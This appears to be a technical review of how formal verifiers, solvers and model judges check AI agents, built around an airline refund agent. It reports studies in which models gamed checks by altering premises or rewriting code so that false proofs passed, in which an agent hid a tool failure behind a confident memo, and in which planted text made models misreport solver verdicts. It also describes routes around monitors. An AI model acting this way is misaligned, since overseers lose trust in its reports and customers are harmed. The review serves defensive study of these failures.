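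*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the Lean premises and the statement before the model writes any proof. For each question, the model argues separately that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the facts don't settle it. The whole response earns one reward for its final answer and format. Each argument also earns its own reward for reaching the right view and being consistent with the rest, and the first two can earn more for a proof that Lean accepts. A good argument can therefore earn credit even if the final answer is wrong. Across six benchmarks, the average gain over the best alternative was between 1.8% and 6.4%, depending on the model. If the fixed translation into Lean is wrong, though, training will reward valid proofs of the wrong statement.

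Training a model on verified reasoning doesn't replace the verifier. Hu and colleagues trained three small models on about 6,000 examples from LogicTrack, many of which contained a faulty step followed by its correction. Llama 3.1's average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 68.1%, higher than when the solver checked its steps during reasoning. But about 42% of its steps failed verification before training and 43% after, compared with 19% when the solver was used.

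Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, show why a solver's acceptance of a translation is poor evidence that the translation is correct. If a problem requires *x* > 5 and the translation says *x* < 5, the solver Z3 reports in both cases that a solution exists. A score based only on that verdict rates the two equally, so across such pairs it can't identify the correct translation better than chance. Used as a training reward, such a score wouldn't favour the correct translation, and training could favour the wrong one if it is easier to write. That last point is an inference, because Singh and colleagues didn't train a translator on such a reward.

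They trained a model to judge translations instead. During training, Z3 tested whether each translation was logically equivalent to a reference. Afterwards, the model scored new translations without a reference. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, it would score the faithful one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for agreement among five translations. On a smaller set, back-translation scored only 58%, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the good results in *claimcheck*.

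The new score measures agreement with a reference, not with what people mean. On disputed cases, it predicted the majority verdict of a panel of language models less well than an ordinary judge (68% against 78%). Of the headline 11.3-point gain in final answers, 9.3 points came from taking a vote among five attempts rather than from the score.

### Combining judged and checkable rewards

A judge can assess what the solver doesn't check, but the result depends on how their scores are combined. LogicTrack uses a weighted sum. If a training reward did this with equal weights, a step with a valid proof but an invented premise would still earn half the marks, whereas multiplying the scores would give it zero. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of combining their two scores when picking solutions, and a weighted product did best by a narrow margin. They chose it because a very low score from either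 source should pull down the total.

A sensible reward for the airline's agent would be zero whenever the agent breaks an encoded rule. Otherwise, it would be the score a judge gives the agent's explanation using a written rubric. A charming message then couldn't make up for a forbidden refund. The agent could still learn to write whatever pleases the judge, so people should score a sample of the explanations themselves.

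### Do models game the translation?

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for cases where a model gets a proof accepted by mistranslating the problem. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked for premises, a statement and a proof in Lean. In some runs, the model had to prove that the conclusion was true, and in others that it was false. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation can't allow both. Some prompts also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

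The models showed no systematic gaming when they wrote everything in one go. When free to choose their answer, they said "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and were right 94% to 98% of the time when they gave a definite answer. Of 124 wrong answers with accepted proofs, 95 came from faithful translations. Unfaithful translations were more common after a hint, but the numbers were small.

The results changed when the model first wrote the premises and then, in a second stage, had to prove the conclusion without altering them. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a failed proof attempt. In more than half of these runs, it added the conclusion as a premise. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises in the second stage, because its errors were already in the translation.

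In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs the unstated fact that Tokyo hosted those games. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't finish the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, although it then reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already mentioned the last Olympics. Its reasoning included a remark that this would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and the error is even harder to find because the answer happened to be right.

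The rule against changing the premises was only an instruction in the prompt. Software could enforce it by comparing the premises before and after, which would stop what GPT-5 did but not what DeepSeek-R1 did. The judge model in the study also missed the DeepSeek-R1 case.

Kim and colleagues tested models without further training, so their mostly reassuring result for single-pass translation doesn't show how a model would behave after long training to produce output that a solver accepts. There is some evidence that pressure to pass widens the gap between valid and faithful translations. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent that formalized mathematical statements produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% were faithful, compared with at most 27.3% for ordinary models given a single attempt. About a third of the agent's valid statements were therefore unfaithful, and repairs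 made in response to compiler errors had introduced some of those mistakes.

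## Designing the steps left to judgment

Software can check much of an agent's reasoning, but the cancellation rule still needs a judge to decide one fact: whether the insurance covers the customer's reason for cancelling. The simplest approach is to show a model the policy and the whole conversation and ask whether the airline owes a refund, but that question combines a date calculation, several database lookups, the logic of the rule and the meaning of a message. If the answer is wrong, nobody can tell which part failed.

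It is better to ask the judge only what software can't work out. Suppose the customer writes, "We can't fly on Friday, Mia has chickenpox." The judge can answer who is ill and whether the customer says the illness prevents the trip. Software can check whether Mia is a passenger on the booking. The airline can decide once, in its written rule, whether the illness of someone who isn't travelling counts. Staff can then label a few hundred old messages and measure how often the judge answers each question correctly.

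### Atomic facts

FormalJudge, the source of the mistranslated hotel rule, reviews an agent's whole run through narrow questions like these. Zhou and colleagues call the answers atomic facts. Each is a yes or a no, the record of the run can settle it, and finding it takes only a small part of that record. The review has four steps:

1. A model breaks the requirements down into atomic facts and rules that combine them.
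2. Software parses the facts it can read directly, such as prices and labels. A model answers the remaining questions.
3. A model writes a Dafny program with the facts as constants and the rules as formulas.
4. Dafny and the solver Z3 decide whether the formulas hold.

In one test, a user asked an agent to read an internal briefing on media ethics and summarise its three most contentious dilemmas. The tool returned an error instead of the document, and the agent wrote a confident memo anyway. FormalJudge's rule for this kind of deception is

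```
concealed_failure = tool_had_error and output_is_substantive
                    and not disclosed_any_problem
```

The first two facts were true and the third was false, so the verdict was "deceptive". A model that judged the whole record at once labeled the agent honest, even with step-by-step reasoning.

Each model gets only the evidence needed to answer its question. The model that checks for tool errors gets the task and the tool results but not the polished memo. The model that checks for a disclosure gets the task and the final answer, because an error message that appears only in the log hasn't been disclosed to the user.

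FormalJudge could parse more with software than it does. The log stores a success flag for every tool call, yet the system prompts a model to look for that flag when judging whether the tools had errors. Software could read the flag and leave the model only the calls flagged as successful that returned something odd. In another test case, a user asks for seven sentences whose first letters spell an insult. Software can join the letters, so a model needs to judge only the resulting phrase.

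### Results and the claim of proof

The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and seven other models as agents. The figures below are averages over the seven agents. For the middle column, the judge wrote and ran its own Python checks for each run.

| Benchmark | Plain judge | Judge with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (harmful actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
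| VitaBench (users' constraints on orders and trips) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (made-up results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 16.6% over the plain judge. The averages in the table give a slightly larger gain of 17.7 percentage points. Narrow questions also suited small models. On Deceivers, a judge with 7 billion parameters correctly judged agents with 72 billion parameters more than 90% of the time.

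Dafny guarantees that each verdict follows from the facts, but it can't detect a wrong fact, so verdicts that the paper presents as mathematical proofs can still be wrong. Suppose the memo had said that "public information on this topic is limited", and the model had counted this as admitting the failure. Then `disclosed_any_problem` would be true, and Dafny would correctly prove from it that this agent concealed nothing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most remaining errors come from choosing and extracting the facts. They also call the design immune to persuasion, but the answer to the disclosure question depends on text that the agent wrote.

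Once every fact has a fixed value, any programming language would compute the same verdict from the formula. The lead over the judge with Python therefore probably comes from the prepared list of facts rather than from proof. The list had a further advantage on Deceivers because the benchmark labels a run with broken tools as deceptive if the agent gives a substantive answer without disclosing the problem, which is almost exactly the formula above. The plain judge was told only to decide whether the agent was honest or deceptive. An airline should give its judge precise criteria too, but this result is weak evidence about deception that the list doesn't cover.

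The reference labels raise another doubt. According to the main text, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged every run three times, and the majority of the nine votes set the label. The judge in the main experiment therefore helped set the labels it was scored against. The appendix describes the labels differently for each benchmark, and for VitaBench it names only Claude Opus 4.5. The plain judge was the same model, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the accuracy figures.

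FormalJudge can also send its findings back to the agent. On Agent-SafetyBench, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of safe responses rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds of feedback that included the Dafny rules and the violations. Feedback from ordinary judges raised the rate to at most 85.5%. Two small Qwen models improved from 30.8% to 49.4% and from 34.3% to 74.2%. But Claude also wrote the rules, and another model gave the pass-or-fail verdict. The score also measures safety and not task completion, so an agent that learned to refuse everything doubtful could score well.

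### How errors add up

The airline's rule for a delay certificate requires five conditions to hold. Only two of them, whether the customer complained and whether they asked for compensation, need a judge. Software can read the other three from the database. If a judge gets each condition right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in 0.97⁵, or 86%, of cases. If it decides only the two that need it, it gets both right in 94% of cases.

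The effect on customers depends on whether the rule joins its facts with "and" or "or". With "and", any single error denies the certificate to an eligible customer, which happens 14% of the time with five judged facts and 6% with two. With "or", one wrong "yes" is enough to grant a refund that isn't due. If a judge supplied `recent`, `airline_cancelled` and `business` for the cancellation rule, nearly 9% of uninsured customers with no valid ground would get a refund.

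Splitting a question can also go too far. If an agent answers three narrow questions with 97% accuracy each, it gets all three right only 91% of the time, which is worse than answering one broad question with 97% accuracy. It would need about 99% accuracy on each narrow question to match that.

A judge's errors are rarely independent, though. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked models simple questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Because their mistakes cluster on particular questions, they got all 16 tries in a group (four per variant) right 85.8% of the time on average, whereas independent errors at 97% accuracy would give 61%.

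Mistakes can also cluster on particular cases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.26 between one judge's errors on different qualities of the same essay. If yes-or-no errors about a conversation had the same correlation, a standard model of clustered errors (the beta-binomial) would give 91% for five judged facts and 95% for two. Parsing would still help, but by four points instead of eight.

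Correlated errors do more damage when a second judge checks the first. If two judges are each wrong 3% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.09% of cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. At that correlation, both would be wrong in 1.2% of cases, about 14 times as often. Kohli's nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time on the main dataset. By the same formula, FormalJudge's three labelling models would be worth about 1.7 independent judges, and asking each three times would add little.

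Later studies with other judges found similar limits. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt are equivalent to 2.6. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat each of its members, but in Kohli's study the best single judge matched or beat the panel. A second judge from another model family may therefore be worth adding, but a ninth judge rarely is.

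### Letting the judge say "cannot tell"

FormalJudge's standard prompt allows only yes or no, so the model has to guess when the record doesn't settle the question. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) instead ask the model whether it can verify each claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. The two answers give four possible results, which would lead to different next steps for the airline.

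| Can verify | Can refute | Example message | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Mia has chickenpox, so we can't fly" | Record the reason as covered |
| No | Yes | "We found somewhere cheaper" | Record it as not covered |
| No | No | "We can't make it, family reasons" | Ask the customer what happened |
| Yes | Yes | "Mia has a cold, and we'd rather go in June anyway" | Send it to a person |

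On factual questions, this raised a combined score for misses and false alarms by about 6 points out of 100, but the judges gave a definite answer to only about 54% of the claims, and each claim took roughly twice as much time and text. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Allen and colleagues scored it only on the claims it answered. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may abstain less.

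Software also needs a rule for handling answers it can't read. The test harness in AgentPolicyForge, a recent study of guards for tool calls, lets the call go ahead if it can't parse the guard's response. For a refund, an unreadable answer should count as "cannot tell".

### One declared predicate

A judged answer can enter a formal rule like any other fact. FormalJudge's rule against phishing, slightly simplified, is

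```
violation = clicked_link and (link_is_suspicious or sender_unknown)
```

Software reads `clicked_link` from the log, while a model decides `link_is_suspicious`. Any proof about the rule takes the model's answer as given.

Allen and colleagues prove that a reasoning system for their logic stays sound and complete when a model supplies the truth of its basic statements, provided that each answer stays fixed once given. Their software therefore stores the first answer. An airline should store it too, because otherwise an agent might repeat the question until it gets a yes.

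A model's judgments can also expose bad rules. Allen and colleagues applied their system to 940 statements about medicines, most of them derived by rules. The model's judgments contradicted 92 of the statements, including a conclusion that opioids are not addictive. The system's logic keeps such contradictions from affecting unrelated conclusions.

For the airline, the declaration of the judged predicate could look like this:

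```
judged predicate: reason_covered
question:  Does the customer say that a passenger's health
           or the weather prevents the trip?
evidence:  the customer's messages and attachments
answers:   yes, no, cannot tell
if unsure: ask the customer once, then send to a person
record:    answer, quoted evidence, model version
```

When the airline changes the model or the question, it can rerun the labelled messages and compare the error rates before using the new version to decide refunds.

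### How well models judge

Early tests of models checking their own plans gave poor results. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 attempt 100 block-stacking problems and check its own plans. It solved 55 with its own criticism, compared with 40 without any and 88 with criticism from VAL. When it checked itself, it approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on three reasoning and planning tasks, a model's criticism of its own answers often made the results worse than its first guess.

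Self-critique worked better when the model was asked better questions. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had the model go through a plan action by action, check each precondition and write down the resulting state. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on a similar set of block problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside checker. On a harder delivery task, it rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. Newer models do better still, as GPT-5's nearly perfect verdicts on PlanBench showed, but VAL can check plans exactly if they are already in formal notation.

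Model judges are more useful for plans with no formal rules. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on finding mistakes in recorded household tasks, such as turning off a microwave that was never on. In a single pass, the models found 68% to 80% of the mistakes, and 85% to 100% of their objections were correct. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised the share found to as much as 90%. The judges tended to miss objects that someone picked up long before using them. Dantas and colleagues classify this study as having a high risk of bias.

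Web tasks gave similar results. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that, in 41 of 50 cases, its researchers agreed with a model's check of whether a step had worked. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that three current low-cost language models matched human labels 70% to 80% of the time on yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice. At 80% accuracy and with independent errors, two judged facts are both right only 64% of the time, so the 97% in the certificate example is optimistic for questions that require careful judgment.

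The most relevant test for an airline is *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which simulates companies with policies such as a $500 limit on transfers. A guard model reads the policy, the user's request, the proposed call and the visible data, then decides whether to block the call. Every violation uses a permitted tool, so the guard has to check the details. The figures cover 1,070 test episodes, half of them with a violation.

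| What decides | Violating episodes missed | Harmless episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised guard | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after ten rounds of training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

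For the agent, the last column counts refusals. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent broke a rule in 98.5% of the violating episodes. The untrained Qwen model also did better with two calls, one to find the relevant clause and evidence and another to make the decision, than with a single question. Misses fell from 24.5% to 16.1% and wrong blocks from 10.7% to 7.7%.

Software can decide all ten types of policy in the test from the call and the data, so the results are a good estimate of what an airline loses by leaving checkable rules to a judge. Shang and colleagues used such software to help build the test set and say that complete executable checks remain usable where they exist, but they did not compare the guards with such checks. At the trained guard's error rates, the airline would lose about $10,200 on the 10,000 monthly requests in the earlier cost example, instead of $4,960.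 The $10,200 figure is probably too high for ordinary customers, because an attacker model wrote the test requests.

### Sending cases to a person

The guards in AgentPolicyForge can also return "verify", which flags a call without stopping it. If a person had reviewed those calls without error, the trained guard's misses would have fallen from 8.2% to 3.0%, and the reviewer would have seen about 5% more of the harmless episodes. Even the untrained model's misses would have fallen to 3.2%, because it had already flagged most of the violations it failed to block. Shang and colleagues did not test this arrangement with real reviewers.

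Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose that a review costs $6, wrongly refusing a refund costs $60, and *p* is the chance that the reason isn't covered. Refunding at once loses *p* times the fare on average, and refusing loses (1 − *p*) times $60. For a $200 fare, a review is cheaper than both when *p* is between 3% and 90%. For an $800 fare, the lower limit drops below 1%. If a wrong refusal cost only $5, like the wrong block in the earlier example, a review would never be worth its cost, and the agent would refuse every doubtful claim. An airline that wants to treat sick customers fairly therefore has to include the customer's loss in the cost of a wrong refusal.

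This calculation needs a believable probability, which most model judges don't provide. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer, with no text. One, Jev, gave well-calibrated probabilities on the two sets of yes-or-no criteria. Passing its doubtful cases to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time.

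Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, a single human rater answered 90.8% of the simple questions correctly, fewer than the best models. In Anthropic's study, people approved most of the planted dangerous commands. A reviewer helps most when they can do something the model can't, such as phone the customer, ask for a doctor's note or make an exception. The airline should send reviewers few cases, each with the narrow question and the evidence attached.

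### Do stronger models move the boundary?

A stronger model makes fewer errors, both on questions a checker can decide and on those it can't. This changes how many formal rules are worth writing, though the checker can still decide only the same questions. In the cost example, if the judge made a tenth as many errors, they would cost the airline $496 a month, less than the $640 it loses to encoding defects in the formal rule. The airline would then do better without the rule, unless the stronger model also translated the policy more accurately.

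Judges may not reach that level soon on every kind of question. When Rao and Callison-Burch tried more expensive models and more reasoning, the judges still repeated the same errors. Claude Sonnet 5 helped label the training data for AgentPolicyForge and could see what each call had done, yet it disagreed with 16% of the violations the software had marked, calling them compliant. Nobody has settled which was right in those cases. Results on planning are also mixed. Frontier models now rival classical planners on some tasks, but the four models in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) failed most problems of 2 to 30 actions, usually because they ignored a precondition. The paper recommends using a validator to block actions whose preconditions aren't met.

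Vague questions may have no single right answer for a better model to find. On the graded criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch used, individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51% to 73% of the time.

The airline can change which steps need judgment by changing its policy. If it required a certificate number that a clinic's system could confirm, `reason_covered` would become a database lookup. But the airline would then also turn away parents who kept a child with chickenpox at home and never saw a doctor.

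## Errors that pass between checked and judged steps

A cancellation can pass every check in the airline's system and still go wrong, because each check depends on something that another step supplies. The rule engine needs the judge's answer about the customer's reason, the plan verifier needs accurate tool contracts, and the customer needs a truthful final message.

Suppose an insured customer has two economy trips, both booked more than 24 hours ago. She writes that she can't fly on Friday because Mia has chickenpox, and asks for a refund. The table lists errors that could occur at each handoff.

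| Handoff | What passes the check | What can still be wrong | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to argument | The reservation number has the right format | It belongs to her other trip | She finds the wrong trip cancelled |
| Message to predicate | The rule permits cancelling when `reason_covered` is true | The judge misread her reason | Often only when staff reread the messages |
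| Contract to tool | The plan refunds every cancelled booking | The refund tool records the refund but sends no money | Bank records don't match booking records |
| Check to action | She has flown no part of the trip | She boards before the agent cancels | A cancelled booking has a used boarding pass |
| Call to retry | The rule permits each refund call | The software repeats a call and pays twice | Refunds exceed the original payment |
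| Monitor to outside world | The rules permit every call the monitor receives | The agent cancels by another route | A cancellation has no matching verdict |
| Verdict to answer | The rule engine refuses the refund | The agent promises it anyway | She complains when no money arrives |

### From the customer's words to the formal rule

A type check accepts any well-formed reservation number, just as the tool in the verifier tax study accepted a search for an invented customer. Comparing the number with the customer's profile rules out other people's bookings, but it doesn't catch an agent that picks the wrong one of the customer's own trips. A confirmation question can catch that mistake if software writes it from the booking record, for example "Cancel Friday's flight to Lisbon for two passengers?" If the agent writes the question, it may describe the trip the customer meant while the cancellation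 call contains the other trip's number.

A misread reason for cancelling is harder to notice. In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules parse the customer's reason for cancelling from the conversation, while their retail rules take an order's original payment method from system records. The customer's wording can therefore affect the airline verdict but not the retail one.

Complaints won't reveal all of these errors. Customers often complain when they are wrongly denied a refund, but they have little reason to when they receive one by mistake. A judge that approves too many refunds will therefore look more accurate than it is. Staff can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of approvals along with the evidence the judge quoted.

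### From the formal model to the real tools

A plan verifier such as Soteria assumes that each tool does what its contract specifies. If an airline's refund tool marks a refund as issued without sending the money, the plan still passes. The airline can catch this by having software compare the payment system's records with the result specified in the contract after each call.

AI models that write such contracts can describe the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the database Etcd, which uses a protocol called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, so its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models of this kind written by frontier AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but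 about 46% on agreement with the real code.

Copying the code too closely causes the opposite problem. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026), an AI agent translated Python programs into Dafny and proved them correct. One faulty program was meant to return the largest number in a list but returned that number plus one. The agent copied the faulty loop into its formal definition of Python's `max` function, so Dafny accepted a proof that the program was correct.

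The contract should come from the tool's documentation, and tests should compare it with the tool's behaviour. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. An airline could do this by cancelling a few thousand generated bookings in a copy of its database.

Data can also change after a correct check. Suppose software confirms at nine o'clock that the customer hasn't flown, she boards the first flight at ten, and a delayed cancel call goes through at eleven. FORGE can wait for missing events, but boarding a flight produces no event in the conversation. The cancel tool can avoid the problem by testing `flown` again in the same database transaction that cancels the booking. Or the call can include the version number of the checked record, and the tool can reject the call if the record has changed since.

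### Routes around the monitor

FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation and faithful observation. Complete mediation means that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect. Faithful observation means that the facts given to the rules correctly describe the events, their connections, the actions and the people involved.

To meet both conditions, developers have to connect the monitor to every place where the agent framework can produce a relevant event or outside effect. It is safer for FORGE to record a connection that didn't exist, which may block a harmless action, than to miss a real one, which the rules then can't take into account. For example, if a new plug-in read email attachments without recording them, FORGE would let the agent act on an attacker's text as if the agent had never read it.

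The agent may also have a second way to cancel, such as a script with its own access to the database. Keeping passwords and access keys away from the agent blocks many such routes. FORGE can approve a web request and then add the credential itself, so the agent never holds it.

This doesn't help if the agent emails a colleague at the refunds desk and writes that the booking qualifies. The rules may allow internal email, and the colleague is authorized to cancel bookings. The airline can detect this by comparing each day's cancellations with the recorded verdicts and investigating any cancellation without a verdict. The comparison only works if staff cancellations also go through the rule engine.

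### When the answer misreports the verdict

Even when the check and the action are both right, the agent may tell the customer the opposite of what it did. A customer who is wrongly told that her trip is cancelled may miss a flight she has paid for.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the use of a solver into three parts. A model *formalizes* the question as a formula, a solver *decides* the formula, and a model *narrates* the result to the user. The solver can support its result with a certificate, which separate software can check without relying on the solver. The certificate can be a solution to the formula or a proof that none exists.

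The certificate covers only the middle step, from formula to verdict. It can be valid even if the formula is a mistranslation, and it does not cover the model's final report to the user. Huang and Deng call this uncertified reporting step the narration gap. Earlier systems that combined models with solvers generally assumed that the model would report the result correctly.

Suppose the rule engine refuses a refund. The agent's message restates the verdict and draws a conclusion from it. Software can check the message in three ways.

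| Agent's message | Does the restated verdict match the real one? | Does the conclusion match the restated verdict? | Does the conclusion match the real verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rules don't allow it, so I can't refund you." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The rules don't allow it, but your refund is on its way." | Yes | No | No |
| "The rules allow it, so your refund is on its way." | No | Yes | No |

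Theorem 1 shows that the check in the last column catches every reversed conclusion and raises no false alarms. Each of the other two checks misses one kind of reversal. The second row's message restates the verdict correctly, so a monitor that compares only the verdicts can't distinguish it from a faithful one. The third row's message looks like a faithful report of the opposite verdict, so a monitor without access to the real verdict can't detect the error.

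Huang and Deng tested whether five open models would correctly report a solver's verdict. Each model received a small logical formula and the Z3 solver's verdict on it, which separate software had confirmed, and had to report the result in two lines. Without an attack, Llama reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 cases, and the other models never did.

In a further 480 trials, an attacker planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside it. The attacker could not change the verdict, but the models still reversed the conclusion in 295 of these trials. In 57% of the reversals, they restated the verdict correctly. Huang and Deng then repeated the trials with a prompt that warned the models not to trust the formula or the notes.

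| Model | Reversed conclusions, no warning | Reversed conclusions, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28% | 1% |
| All five | 61% | 14% |

Subtler planted text worked about as often as blatant text (59% and 64%), so the models weren't simply obeying planted commands. gpt-oss was the easiest model to mislead with planted text, even though it never contradicted a verified verdict under pressure from the user in a separate test. When the attacker wrote the text to counter the warning, the more effective of two attempts still reversed 43% of conclusions.

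With the warning, reversals in which the model restated the verdict correctly fell from about 169 to 36, and open reversals, in which it also misstated the verdict, fell from about 126 to 32. These counts don't support Huang and Deng's argument that the warning mostly removes open reversals and does little about the others. But a monitor that compared only the verdicts would still have missed the 36 reversals with a correctly restated verdict.

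The rates may be lower for the models an airline would use, since the largest model in the study has 20 billion parameters and none are frontier models. But models can misreport a result even without an attacker, as GPT-4o sometimes did in the solver-routing tests.

Whatever the error rate, the remedy is for software to send the conclusion to the user directly, since it has to compute the right conclusion anyway to check one against the real verdict. Formally, a perfect monitor exists exactly when software can compute the answer from the verdict (Theorem 2). For the airline, software would put the rule engine's refusal straight into the fixed message that lists the failed conditions and take the amount of any refund from the payment record.

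If the agent adds its own paragraph below the fixed message, it could still promise a refund there. In the experiment, software could easily find the conclusion in a two-line answer, but finding it in ordinary prose requires a judge. The safest design is to send only the fixed message when money is at stake and have the agent write about other matters separately.

### Where verified software has failed

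Engineers' long experience with proving software correct suggests where errors remain after a proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs that keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

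| Location | Bugs | Example | Similar error at the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | After a temporary error opening a file, a server treated the file as missing and answered as if earlier operations had never happened | A failed lookup counts as "nothing flown" |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once | A repeated refund call pays twice |
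| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool treated a crash of the prover as a successful proof | The monitor crashes and the call goes through |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None | None |

The specification bug did not affect IronFleet's original code, because that code removed duplicate requests. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this, the system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. An airline can prevent double refunds by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system ignore any number it has already processed. The formal rule should also require this check, so that verification fails if a later code change removes it.

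The build tool searched the verifier's output for a count of errors, found none, and stopped before the line reporting that the prover had crashed. It would then have accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues recommend designing tools to treat any unexpected failure as a failed verification, and regularly testing them on programs that should fail. Similarly, an airline can regularly send its monitor a forbidden test cancellation and raise an alarm if the monitor allows it.

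Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the verified systems, so finding none is good evidence for the proofs. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, but those systems are larger and have far more users, so the comparison is rough. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a verified part fails only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching one. The connecting code has no such protection, but it was typically only a few hundred lines long. Their testing toolkit for the specifications, connecting code and verification tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

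Compiler testing shows a similar pattern. An earlier study cited by Fonseca and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. The testers found incorrect translations in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the C code, but none in its verified optimization stages.

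The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires for every input. The original 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. A faulty memory chip could therefore make seL4 misbehave without contradicting the proof.

### Proofs that AI agents write

AI agents can now write proofs that would once have taken experts years, but they can also change what they are proving. Lahiri tested this on 103 correct and 103 buggy Python programs. When an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol could write its own Dafny version of each program and revise it after failed attempts, Dafny accepted its proofs for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. The agent had rewritten the code in 57% of the false proofs, restated the goal using invented functions in 35%, and added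 an explicit assumption in 8%.

The agent did much better when it had to translate each program before seeing the goal, and software then stopped it from changing the translation, the goal or the assumptions about inputs. With these restrictions, it reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 118 of those verdicts were right. Most of the wrong verdicts came from preconditions, such as whether an input could be negative. An agent that must prove its own plan safe needs the same restrictions.

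The largest recent project avoids translating source code by working on the compiled program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software with random inputs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines. A proof checker can process proofs too long for anyone to read, but people still have to review what the theorems state and how they model the computer.

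According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover only 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The test programs are single-threaded, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when several threads use a library at once. A library could also calculate the wrong refund and still satisfy the theorems.

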